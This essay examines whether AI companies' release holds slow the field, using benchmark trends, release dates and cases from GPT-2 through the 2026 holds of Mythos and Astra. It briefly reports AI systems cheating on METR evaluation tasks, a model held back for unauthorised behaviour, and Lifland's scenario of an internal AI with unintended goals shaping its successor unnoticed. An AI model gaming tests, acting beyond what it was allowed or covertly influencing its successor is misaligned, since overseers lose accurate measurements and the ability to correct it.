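Lifland argues in *Beware delaying public deployment* that a wide gap between a company's internal and public models is dangerous. A company might use an AI internally to build a more capable one. If the first AI has goals that its developers didn't intend, or serves only a handful of people, it can shape its successor to match. By the time anyone tests the successor for release, it may be too late to correct this. Lifland therefore thinks internal use is a better point to intervene than public release. Anthropic seems to accept part of this argument, since its spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

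A wide gap could also do harm by giving society less time to understand and respond to new capabilities, and by leaving a few companies with more of the power that comes with them. Outside researchers would lack the best models for studying AI safety. Lifland thinks sharing a model with selected partners gives only a small part of the benefit of a full release.

In the essay, Lifland tentatively recommends delaying a release only if the company also slows development and internal use. Applying this to Mythos, Lifland would have released it soon after training because a model at that level poses little risk of a global catastrophe.

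Lifland grants several arguments on the other side:

- Releasing a model helps rivals with their research, which brings dangerous AI closer and reduces the leader's advantage.
- Holding back a model probably reduces misuse over the following weeks and months. The effect over one to five years is less clear, because releasing models gradually helps people learn about the risks and lets more of them work on defences.
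- Companies could try to keep the public well behind for good, so that defenders always have better models than attackers. That would be expensive and take a lot of discipline, and a sudden release later on could catch everyone unprepared.
- A period of internal use might help a company judge whether its model is safe. Lifland would rather companies learned this somewhere with lower stakes than AI research.
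- Delaying a release could lead a company or government to delay internal use or development as well, even if the delay does harm by itself.

The first of these is the most directly relevant to the pace of AI, and here Lifland agrees that withholding a model slows the field. The argument for releasing anyway is that a somewhat faster field with a narrow gap is safer than a slower one with a wide gap. This argument is stronger the more of their research companies hand over to AI. DeepMind's figures suggest that people still direct most of the work, which gives an internal model fewer chances to influence its successor unnoticed.

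Events in 2026 give mixed support to the last point. OpenAI slowed Astra's development as well as delaying its release because it was concerned about the model's hacking abilities. Axios reports that a member of OpenAI's technical staff described the company as "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, but its own staff used the model heavily, and the company then moved on to Model 2.

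Lifland would reverse the usual order for models close to automating AI research, letting the public use a model before the company's own researchers do. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow this only if the company were ready to release the model within two weeks of finishing its training.

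## Whether release dates and capability trends show any slowdown

Release dates and benchmark scores cover the whole field, while company disclosures cover only a few labs at a few points in time. In 2026 the dates and scores show one apparent lull, from mid-June to the end of August, followed by a burst of stronger models. They are strong evidence against a large slowdown of the public frontier, but a single release could easily be held back for less than about two months without showing up in them.

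### How often companies release

Because "flagship" is a loose term, a release counts here if it scored higher on the ECI than every earlier model from the same company. The table shows the median number of days between such releases, calculated from Epoch AI's dates and scores for models released up to 13 August 2026. It leaves out OpenAI's Pro editions, which use more computing power on the same model. Each gap counts towards the year it ended.

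| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 85 | 120 | 53 |
| Anthropic | 124 | 75 | 56 |
| Google | 133 | 68 | 134 |
| xAI | – | 76 | 141 |
| Meta | 186 | 256 | 92 |
| DeepSeek | 210 | 94 | 98 |
| Alibaba | 181 | 93 | 62 |
| Moonshot | – | 117 | 83 |
| Z.ai | – | 83 | 55 |

Many of these medians are based on only two or three gaps. xAI's 2026 figure is also too high, because Epoch has no score for Grok 4.1, which came out in November 2025. Releases were much less frequent in 2023, when Meta released LLaMA on 24 February, OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, Google released PaLM 2 on 17 May and Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July. OpenAI did not beat GPT-4's score until 9 April 2024.

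Most companies released better models more often in 2026 than in 2025, but more frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress. Between December 2024 and December 2025, OpenAI improved on its best standard model three times and gained 10.6 points. Over the next seven months, it improved on its best model four times and gained 7.8 points. The typical time between improvements fell by more than half, while the gain per month rose only from 0.9 points to 1.1. OpenAI was mostly dividing its progress into smaller steps. For example, GPT-5.4 came four weeks after GPT-5.3 Codex and scored 0.3 points higher.

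Google's total releases suggested that it was speeding up, even though its releases of top models had nearly stopped. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Pro疑似泄露，“AI减速”又成空话* (2026) describes how the company updated its smaller Flash model about every three weeks in late summer while its top Pro line had nothing new. The public waited almost eight months between Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and Gemini 4 Argon in October.

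### The summer of 2026

The next table lists the main releases of 2026 alongside the highest ECI score any public model had reached by the end of each month. Pro editions set some of these records.

| Month | Main releases (day of the month) | Highest ECI |
|---|---|---|
| January | Kimi K2.5 (27) | 155.1 |
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex (5), GLM-5 (11), Grok 4.20 (17), Gemini 3.1 Pro (19) | 156.2 |
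| March | GPT-5.4 (5), Qwen 3.6 Plus (31) | 158.6 |
| April | GLM-5.1 (7), Muse Spark (8), Claude Opus 4.7 (16), Kimi K2.6 (20), GPT-5.5 (23), DeepSeek V4 Pro (24) | 161.7 |
| May | Qwen 3.7 Max (19), Claude Opus 4.8 (28) | 161.7 |
| June | Claude Fable 5 (9), GLM-5.2 (16) | 162.5 |
| July | Grok 4.5 (8), GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 (9), Kimi K3 (16), Claude Opus 5 (24) | 162.5 |
| August | Qwen 3.8 Max (2), Muse Spark 1.2 (5), Grok 4.6 (12), Gemini 3.7 Flash (13), GLM-5.3 (by 21) | 162.5 |
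| September | Claude Fable 5.1 (1), Gemini 3.8 Flash (2), GPT-6 Astra and Muse Spark 1.3 (by 4) | 169 |
| October | Claude Opus 5.5 (by 13), Gemini 4 Argon (13) | 169 |
| November | Kimi K3.1 Pro (4), Claude Fable 5.2 (9), GPT-6.2 Astra (by 17) | 174 |

By August, people following the industry had noticed the flat stretch. On the 19th, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) described the frontier as "sort of paused" and listed several possible reasons, including alarm at what the newest models could do, runaway spending and a shortage of computing power. Dylan Patel's complaint that politics was slowing releases appeared the same day.

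The number of releases didn't fall after Fable 5 came out. Epoch's data contain 20 models from the 65 days after its release and 20 from the 65 days up to and including it. But Fable 5's score of 162.5 remained the record for 84 days, until Anthropic released Fable 5.1.

An 84-day record is long by recent standards, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record in the summer of 2024 lasted just as long. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year and OpenAI's o1 for a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the median time at the top has been about seven weeks since February 2024. The typical gap between records has changed little, from 62 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 49 in 2026.

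Another index shows hardly any lull. On a new mix of tests that Artificial Analysis introduced in early September, Claude Opus 5 scores 51 and Fable 5 scores 50. By that measure, Opus 5 took the lead on 24 July, after an ordinary wait of six and a half weeks. On the ECI, Opus 5 scored 0.9 points below Fable 5, so the length of the lull depends on a difference well within the margin of error.

Releases sped up sharply from September. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta all released models within about four days, according to a 4 September leaderboard update from Artificial Analysis (2026) and Google's own dates. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. A week later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) listed those two models as the top two on the ECI.

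### The trend in ECI scores

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, up from 6 points a year before that. The 14-point rate comes from a straight line fitted to the 13 models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026. Epoch extends the line to the end of 2026, with a 90 percent prediction interval for the next record.

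The first half of 2026 was close to that line. From GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to Fable 5 in June, the record rose 7.4 points in 180 days, a rate of 15 points a year. By 27 August the record was 2.5 points below the line, but a record always falls behind the trend until a new one replaces it. The next record's score is therefore a better test for a slowdown than that gap. The line predicted about 165.2 for 1 September, and Fable 5.1 scored 166.

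If companies only withhold finished models, the best results from public models should stay flat and then jump back to the earlier trend. If the underlying work slows, the next record and later ones should fall below that trend. Results from the summer and autumn of 2026 fit the first pattern, although an ordinary gap between releases would look the same.

If anything, progress seems to have sped up in the autumn. Fable 5.2's score of 174 is about six points above the trend line, or five months of progress at the usual rate. The score is at the top of Epoch's prediction interval for mid-November, so it is surprising but not implausible. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that the group changed its method for calculating the index on 4 November, which may account for part of the jump. Establishing a second acceleration would require more models, all scored with the new method.

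Even the first acceleration is less certain than the two straight lines suggest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures of capability by how well each curve predicts later data. On three of the measures, progress became two to three times faster with reasoning models. On the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts allowed, a single straight line fitted best. Several curves did about equally well on each measure, so Epoch couldn't determine a growth rate. The three measures that showed an acceleration also lean towards programming and mathematics, where developers can use reinforcement learning most easily because a computer can check answers automatically.

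An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the speed-up to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. If even a near doubling of the growth rate is this hard to date, a brief change of a few percent would be much harder to detect. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, researchers build benchmarks around the models they have, so the 2024 speed-up itself may partly be an artefact of measurement that the ECI shares with other measures.

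### Time horizons

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) finds that horizons doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023.

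Progress looked even faster early in 2026. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, doubling roughly every three and a half months. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. The forecaster's median guess for the end of 2026 had been 24 hours.

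METR's figures can't show whether the predicted slowdown came. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. If time horizons doubled every 131 days from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the best models would have passed 16 hours around the end of March. METR's update log ends on 8 May, with no figures for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, and on 6 October Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found no later update.

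The uncertainty on a single model is also very large. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the suite has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. At the recent rate of progress METR has measured, a factor of two is more than four months of progress. A six-week delay would lower the best horizon by about 20 percent, while switching to another reasonable statistical curve can lower it by up to 35 percent.

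METR's treatment of cheating can change the estimate even more. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports an estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. At one doubling every 131 days, that gap equals about 20 months of progress.

### How long a delay would show up

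The ECI is the better measure, and its trend line shows the frontier gaining 14 points a year, or about 1.2 a month. At that rate, if one company held back a record-setting model for six weeks, the delay would equal about 1.6 points of progress. Epoch's comparison of open-weight and closed models gives a higher estimate of three points, because it equated eight points with a four-month lag, or two points a month. The trend line is a more direct guide, since the four-month figure depends on Epoch's lenient matching rule.

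Epoch's 90 percent interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, about three points either side of the estimate. The delay's effect, 1.6 ECI points, is about half that margin of error. The effect is also small on individual tests. It adds about three percentage points to a mid-range score on WeirdML and eight on ARC-AGI, calculated from the slopes in Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

Scores also change when Epoch AI recalculates its index. Between spring and September, GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose from 159.4 to 161.7, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 156.6 to 154.6. Both changes are larger than the effect of a six-week delay, and they can reverse the order of companies. On the spring scores, Google reached 156 two weeks before OpenAI, but on the September scores, OpenAI reached it first and Google followed six months later. The lag of two to six weeks between leading American companies comes from the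 spring scores, so it could easily be too short.

The record may also rise during a hold because a rival reaches the same level. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models set a new ECI record. Another company released a model at least as good within six weeks in five cases, and within three months in nine. So if one of these 17 models, chosen at random, had been held back for six weeks, there is about a 30 percent chance that the record would have been just as high by the end of the hold as without it. For a three-month hold, the chance is about 50 percent. These counts treat the scores as exact, so they exclude near misses such as Claude Opus 4.6, which came within 0.1 points of GPT-5.2 Pro's December 2025 record eight weeks after it was set.

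If no rival steps in, a hold has to be fairly long before it stands out:

- *By dates:* the typical gap between records is about seven weeks, and the longest since February 2024 was 15. A six-week hold would stretch a typical gap to 13 weeks, which is within the normal range. It would take a hold of more than eight weeks to break the pattern.
- *By scores:* on 27 August, the lower edge of Epoch's prediction interval was 3.3 points below the trend. The next record would fall outside the interval only if the whole public frontier were running almost three months late.

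A single hold of less than about two months is therefore practically impossible to detect, and even a three-month hold would show only if no other company released a comparable model in the meantime. Repeated delays would be easier to detect. Past records scatter around the trend line with a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 points, so the average of four records has an error of about 0.6 points. If every record came six weeks late, the resulting shift of 1.6 points might be detectable after four records. Collecting four would take more than six months at the current rate, and the underlying trend would have to stay the same throughout.

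### Do companies rush to release first?

If competition sets release dates, the dates may show a pattern. Qi derives testable predictions from a model in which each company wants to release just before its rivals. Releases should cluster, the gaps between them should shrink as more companies reach the frontier, and a company with a larger improvement should wait longer to release it.

As an example of clustered releases, Qi cites November 2025, when four companies released frontier models "within six days". The releases spanned 11 days by Epoch's dates, from GPT-5.1 on 13 November to Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, with Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro in between.

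From January to 13 August 2026, the five American companies in the first table released 16 models that beat their own previous best. If the companies had chosen dates independently, about five of the 16 would have come within three days of a rival's by chance. Nine did, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day. That gives the prediction some support, but 16 releases is a small sample, and shared working days and holidays could also bring release dates together.

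The second prediction holds mainly for early 2024, when other companies caught up with GPT-4 and the gaps between records fell from a year to around two months. The gaps have shrunk only slightly since then, even though several more companies have come close to the frontier.

Evidence for the third prediction is weak. Across the 16 records from April 2024 to June 2026, longer gaps tended to come before larger jumps, with a correlation of 0.46. But this is entirely due to o1-mini and o1, the first reasoning models, which each added more than six points after a gap of about three months. Without them, the correlation is slightly negative. The correlation is a poor test anyway, because steady progress would also produce larger jumps after longer gaps, even if nobody held anything back. A proper test would compare the size of each improvement with the time between finishing a model and releasing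 it, but companies seldom disclose when they finish. The long waits for GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, both large improvements, fit the prediction.

### What else changed at the same time

Even a clear change in the trend would be hard to attribute to holds, because developers changed several other things during the same period, including their computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The trend line already includes steady growth in computing, so only a change in that growth rate would distort the comparison. If a company received a large batch of new chips during a hold, its progress could speed up enough to hide any slowdown the hold caused. A chip shortage could also slow progress in a way that is mistaken for the effect of a hold.

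New training methods have had a larger effect on AI progress than any release delay on record. The move to reasoning models more than doubled the slope of the ECI within a few months, and another change of that kind could outweigh a year of delayed releases. AI's help with research may also be speeding up progress. According to Huxiu, Anthropic disclosed in September that Claude could lead 26 percent of the company's AI research tasks, up from less than 1 percent in February or March.

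Smaller and more frequent versions can make progress look smoother or faster than it is. Epoch's study of acceleration checks for this by also drawing straight lines between records and comparing progress day by day, and its main conclusions stay the same. Frequent updates can also make a hold look shorter than it is, because a company can keep releasing slightly improved versions of an older model while it withholds its best one.

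Finally, once models reach the top of a benchmark, further progress no longer shows, and the resulting plateau looks like a slowdown. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, which measures how much Astra can do without writing out its reasoning first, reports that the model scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. Adding harder tests solves this problem but changes the measure. In June and July 2026 Epoch AI began tracking 22 more benchmarks, and seven of the latest ones feed into the ECI, so the index was changing during the same summer in which its record did not rise.

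## Early cases, from GPT-2 to the first Claude

The effect of holding back a single model is hard to see in a trend line, but the model's history can show what its developer and rivals did while it was held back. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all held back language models between 2019 and early 2023. The race between AI companies began in earnest towards the end of that period, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. These early cases can be read as evidence that restraint delayed the race by some months, or that it only gave the lead to whichever company released first.

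### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The company had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, could sometimes write a page of coherent text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company worried people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. OpenAI therefore published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the data and the training code.

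*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI released the larger versions of GPT-2 in stages over the next nine months. The credibility scores in the table come from OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, who asked people to rate, out of 10, how credible they found text from three of the versions.

| Release | Parameters | Credibility score |
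|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | – |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The public waited longest for the full GPT-2 model, which was the smallest improvement over the version before it. It scored only 0.19 points higher than the August version, and OpenAI gave this small difference as a reason for releasing it.

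In the meantime, four research groups studied the larger versions, looking at misuse, bias and ways to detect machine-written text. OpenAI also kept building new models. It had a somewhat larger version of GPT-2 by April 2019, and in May 2020 it described GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

Other people could build GPT-2 themselves, as OpenAI had expected. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, though nobody had yet published a full-size version. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers.

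Later that month, two master's students at Brown University published their copy of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) reports that the students had never worked on language models before. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Since OpenAI hadn't released its training data, they made their own by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The training used about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. The copy predicted text about as well as the original on most datasets.

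The public therefore waited about six months for a model of this kind, even though OpenAI held its own back for nine. Replication was also getting cheaper. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate that the cost of training a model at GPT-2's level has fallen from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost would have halved during those nine months.

Several developers followed OpenAI's example, which gives some support to the view that restraint gained time. The Grover team and Hugging Face both kept back their largest models, and AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. But these groups continued their research while withholding models. At least by model size, the technical frontier moved past GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding it. By August, Nvidia had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many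 as OpenAI's largest, and other developers released models larger than GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished its staged release.

OpenAI didn't lose its lead by holding back GPT-2, either, and GPT-3 put the company clearly ahead in 2020. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that the decision to hold back GPT-2 made OpenAI widely known, and that some researchers dismissed it as a stunt.

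OpenAI didn't intend to slow the field when it held back GPT-2. In its announcement, it argued that nobody could control this kind of research "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole". According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the company hoped to gain time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society get used to such models.

By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues conclude that staged release mainly affects people with limited or moderate skills and resources. They also write that when OpenAI announced GPT-2, it didn't know how soon other labs would have similar models, and that it was mostly unable to find out how far attempts at replication had got. OpenAI was therefore deciding how long to hold the model back without knowing how far behind other labs were.

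Staged release can also fail much faster than it did with GPT-2. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers and planned to publish the parameters later. The parameters leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Google's chatbots

Google withheld its chatbots for about three years. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* traces the work to a side project by Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer. Google described the chatbot, then called Meena, in a 2020 research paper. The team wanted to release it, at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leadership refused because the chatbot didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project.

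The team kept working on the chatbot, and Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, the design behind modern language models, joined the project. The researchers gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. In May 2021, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed the public two prerecorded conversations with it. According to Blake Lemoine, then a Google engineer, the company considered releasing a version at its May 2022 conference but dropped the idea after he concluded that LaMDA was sentient and caused a controversy inside the company. Google fired him the same year.

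De Freitas and Shazeer had already left Google in late 2021, frustrated that they couldn't release their work to the public. They founded Character, which released chatbots in 2022. Google therefore lost some of its expertise to a competitor by holding back their work, and an earlier release might have prevented this.

#### The reasons Google gave

At a Google meeting about a week after ChatGPT came out, staff asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, according to a CNBC report relayed in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, replied that Google had much more "reputational risk" than a small startup if it gave people wrong information, and that the technology wasn't ready for a broad rollout.

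Later explanations differ mainly in how much weight they give to safety. Pichai stresses product quality. In The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026), he recalls that LaMDA still gave answers that could be dangerous or inconsistent because Google hadn't done enough training with human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to guide its further training.

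In Kantrowitz's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Nemade puts more emphasis on public relations, citing Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users goaded into praising Hitler in 2016. Google co-founder Sergey Brin says in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025) that the company was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". Fox Business adds that executives worried about harm to search advertising, which brought in most of the parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion.

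It is also unclear how good the withheld model was. Kantrowitz describes it as equal to ChatGPT and perhaps better. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief and a former Google employee, rates it about as highly in ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT*. But if Pichai is right about the missing human feedback, Google still had work to do on LaMDA before it could release anything comparable to ChatGPT.

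#### After ChatGPT

Google's standards for release changed quickly. According to Quartz, the company gave its staff 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT. On 6 February 2023 it announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). It opened a waiting list for Bard in the United States and Britain on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's launch (Fortune, 2023). Google said it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products and, given the excitement about chatbots, wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

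The company also merged its two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, and started work on Gemini, the family of models that replaced LaMDA.

Before Bard, Lemoine predicted in TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* that Google would release LaMDA if ChatGPT became a real threat, and that it would easily beat ChatGPT. Only the first prediction came true. In May 2023, The Verge's *Google needs to stop throwing good money after Bard* described a rough six months in which Google had failed to catch up. But two years after ChatGPT's launch, Gemini models were among the top-ranked chatbots, and by December 2025 they were doing well enough for OpenAI to declare its own "Code Red".

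#### Time gained by Google's caution

Google's hold was the longest of these cases, so it could have delayed the race the most. If a public Google chatbot had caused as much excitement in 2020 as ChatGPT did in 2022, the race would have begun more than two years earlier.

An earlier release of Google's chatbot LaMDA would probably not have set off a race, because OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-3 in 2020 and the reaction was small compared with the reaction to ChatGPT. A chatbot probably had to be both capable and pleasant to use to set off a race, and LaMDA may not have reached that point until 2022. Holding LaMDA back also did little to keep Google's methods from rivals, because Google had published its research on the transformer, and OpenAI built its GPT models on that design.

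Google might have released a chatbot soon even without ChatGPT. In NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, Pichai estimates that the company would probably have launched one "maybe a few months down the line". Nemade is convinced that it would have withheld the technology. ITPro's *Google's latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered* notes that nobody outside the company knew whether ChatGPT had brought Bard's launch forward. Google's refusals in 2020 and 2022 make Nemade's version more plausible, but Pichai was better placed to know the company's plans at the end of 2022.

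According to Brin, Google was afraid to release chatbots and also underinvested in computing power for them after publishing the transformer research. The company was therefore slower to develop chatbots as well as to release them. Brin doesn't claim that the fear caused the underinvestment, though a company with no plans to sell a chatbot has less reason to pay for a bigger one. Any slowdown of the technical frontier in these years could have come from the underinvestment, even if holding back release had no effect.

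### The first Claude

Dario Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement. By 2022 he was running Anthropic and had a similar decision to make. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he recounts that the company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months. The technology was so new that Anthropic wasn't sure how safe the model was, and it also wasn't sure that it wanted "to be the ones to kind of kick off a race".

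Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, but the model was probably ready around September 2022, about two and a half months before ChatGPT came out. Amodei believes that Anthropic arguably could have seized "the ChatGPT moment" and that holding Claude back had real commercial consequences, but that the decision set the company's culture.

If this account is right, Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back delayed the start of the race by two or three months at most. Anthropic then waited another three or four months after ChatGPT had started the race, a delay that only the concern about safety could still justify. During that time, OpenAI won customers who might have gone to Anthropic.

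Amodei's account isn't enough to confirm the estimate. Anthropic was small and little known outside the field, so its chatbot might have attracted far less attention than OpenAI's did. OpenAI might also have responded to an early Claude by launching ChatGPT sooner, in which case the public and the industry would have taken notice in October instead of November. Amodei doesn't describe what Anthropic did with the model in the meantime. He also heads the company and offered the account as an example of its commitment to its mission.

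Anthropic eventually caught up despite the delay. By November 2026, its Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest ECI score of any public model.

### GPT-4

OpenAI was holding back a stronger model, GPT-4, during the same months. It finished the main training run in early August 2022 and released the model 218 days later, on 14 March 2023. Some of the public used GPT-4 earlier without knowing it, because Microsoft's new Bing search engine was already running on it when it opened to testers in February. Measured to the Bing opening, the hold lasted six months instead of seven.

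OpenAI's own staff used GPT-4 for most of the time the company held it back. OpenAI also built and launched ChatGPT on an older, weaker model, almost four months after GPT-4 had finished training. ChatGPT started the race even though OpenAI's best model was still unreleased. A company that wants to avoid setting off a race may have to worry more about how easily people can use a model than about how capable it is.

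There is little sign that OpenAI used the hold to get far ahead on a successor. In April 2023 Altman said the company was not yet training GPT-5, and OpenAI didn't beat GPT-4's score on the ECI until April 2024, 20 months after GPT-4's training ended. Research on the next generation may well have begun during the hold, but it didn't produce a better public model quickly. GPT-4 was also much less useful for AI research than the models companies now keep in-house, so early access to it helped less.

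No competitor took the lead while OpenAI held back GPT-4. Rivals did not catch up until early 2024, about a year and a half after the model finished training. This is the only early case in which the public waited for the full length of the hold.

Whether the hold also slowed those rivals depends on what was limiting them. If they needed to study GPT-4 publicly for about a year before they could match it, an August 2022 release could have let them catch up as much as seven months sooner. If they mainly needed more chips, money or determination, ChatGPT's success mattered more to them than GPT-4's release date. Google declared its code red almost three months before GPT-4 was released, which suggests that ChatGPT was the main motivation, at least for Google. For other developers, computing power had been the main obstacle to copying GPT-3, and GPT-4 needed far more of it.

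### Months gained or a lead given away

When ChatGPT launched, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were all withholding other language models. The table shows how long the public waited for each capability, assuming ChatGPT was comparable to LaMDA and the first Claude.

| Model | Ready | Developer's release | First comparable release by a rival | Public delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | February 2019 | November 2019 | August 2019 | 6 months |
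| Google's Meena and LaMDA | 2020 at the earliest | March 2023, as Bard | November 2022 | up to almost 3 years |
| First Claude | about September 2022 | March 2023 | November 2022 | 2 to 3 months |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | early 2024 | 7 months |

The effect of a hold depended largely on whether a rival caught up before it ended. OpenAI released GPT-4 long before anyone could match it, so the hold delayed public access for its full length and OpenAI lost no ground to competitors. Google and Anthropic were still holding back their models when a rival released its own, and from then on they lost ground in the market without keeping the capability from anyone. The Brown students also released a full-size version of GPT-2 before OpenAI did, but they weren't trying to build a business, so OpenAI lost no customers to them.

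Google and Anthropic gave up a market lead by releasing late. OpenAI gained users, attention and a head start in selling AI, but not a lasting lead in capability, since both companies later overtook it at times. Late release doesn't seem to have permanently damaged either company's research, although both might have advanced faster with the money they missed.

The argument that restraint slowed AI progress depends on whether it delayed the race that began with ChatGPT's release. OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4 by that point, but ChatGPT led Google to reorganise its research and brought heavy investment into the industry, and both probably sped up later models. If restraint delayed the start of the race, it could also have delayed some of those later models, by at most the same number of months.

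For Anthropic, that means two or three months, and perhaps none. Google's contribution could be larger, but the weak response to GPT-3 is a reason not to add the years before 2022. The most plausible total is between zero and about a year. The upper end requires that Google had a chatbot good enough to start a race by early 2022. Better evidence on LaMDA, such as a comparison of Google's spring 2022 version with the first version of ChatGPT, would narrow the range.

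## The release holds of 2026 and what rivals did meanwhile

Between April and November 2026, six release holds affected the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies chose four of the holds, and the US government ordered or requested the other two. Rivals were much closer behind than they had been with GPT-2 and GPT-4, and outside testers examined several of the models, so the dates when others reached the same level are fairly well known.

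| Model | Known to exist | Start of hold and reason | Release | Strongest rival release in between | Public leader afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | 7 April, hacking ability | Partners only; Fable 5, of the same class, on 9 June | GPT-5.5, 23 April | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Before 9 June | 12 June, government order over a suspected way round the safeguards | Mythos 5 to approved partners from 26 June; Fable 5 back on 1 July | GLM-5.2, 16 June | Anthropic |
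| GPT-5.6 | 24 June | Late June, White House request over cybersecurity | Approved customers in late June; everyone on 9 July | Fable 5's return, 1 July | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August | 7 August, hacking ability | In phases from 3 September | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September | 28 September, unauthorised behaviour | None; GPT-6.2 Astra out by 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November | Anthropic |
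| Anthropic's next frontier models | 30 November | Announced 30 November, weak misuse filters | None by 5 December | None at the level of Fable 5.2 | Anthropic |

The last column is based on ECI scores. OpenAI didn't say in its announcements when it finished its three models, so the second column gives the time by which outsiders or staff knew of them.

Google, Meta and xAI also had delayed models, but the usual explanations were poor performance and infrastructure problems. The table excludes these delays because a company isn't holding a model back if the model isn't good enough to sell or no data centre is ready to run it.

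### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own code and in open-source software. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that the company's last public model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, while Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands. The new model could also write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a system. In 83.1 percent of cases, it reproduced a flaw and wrote a working exploit on the first attempt.

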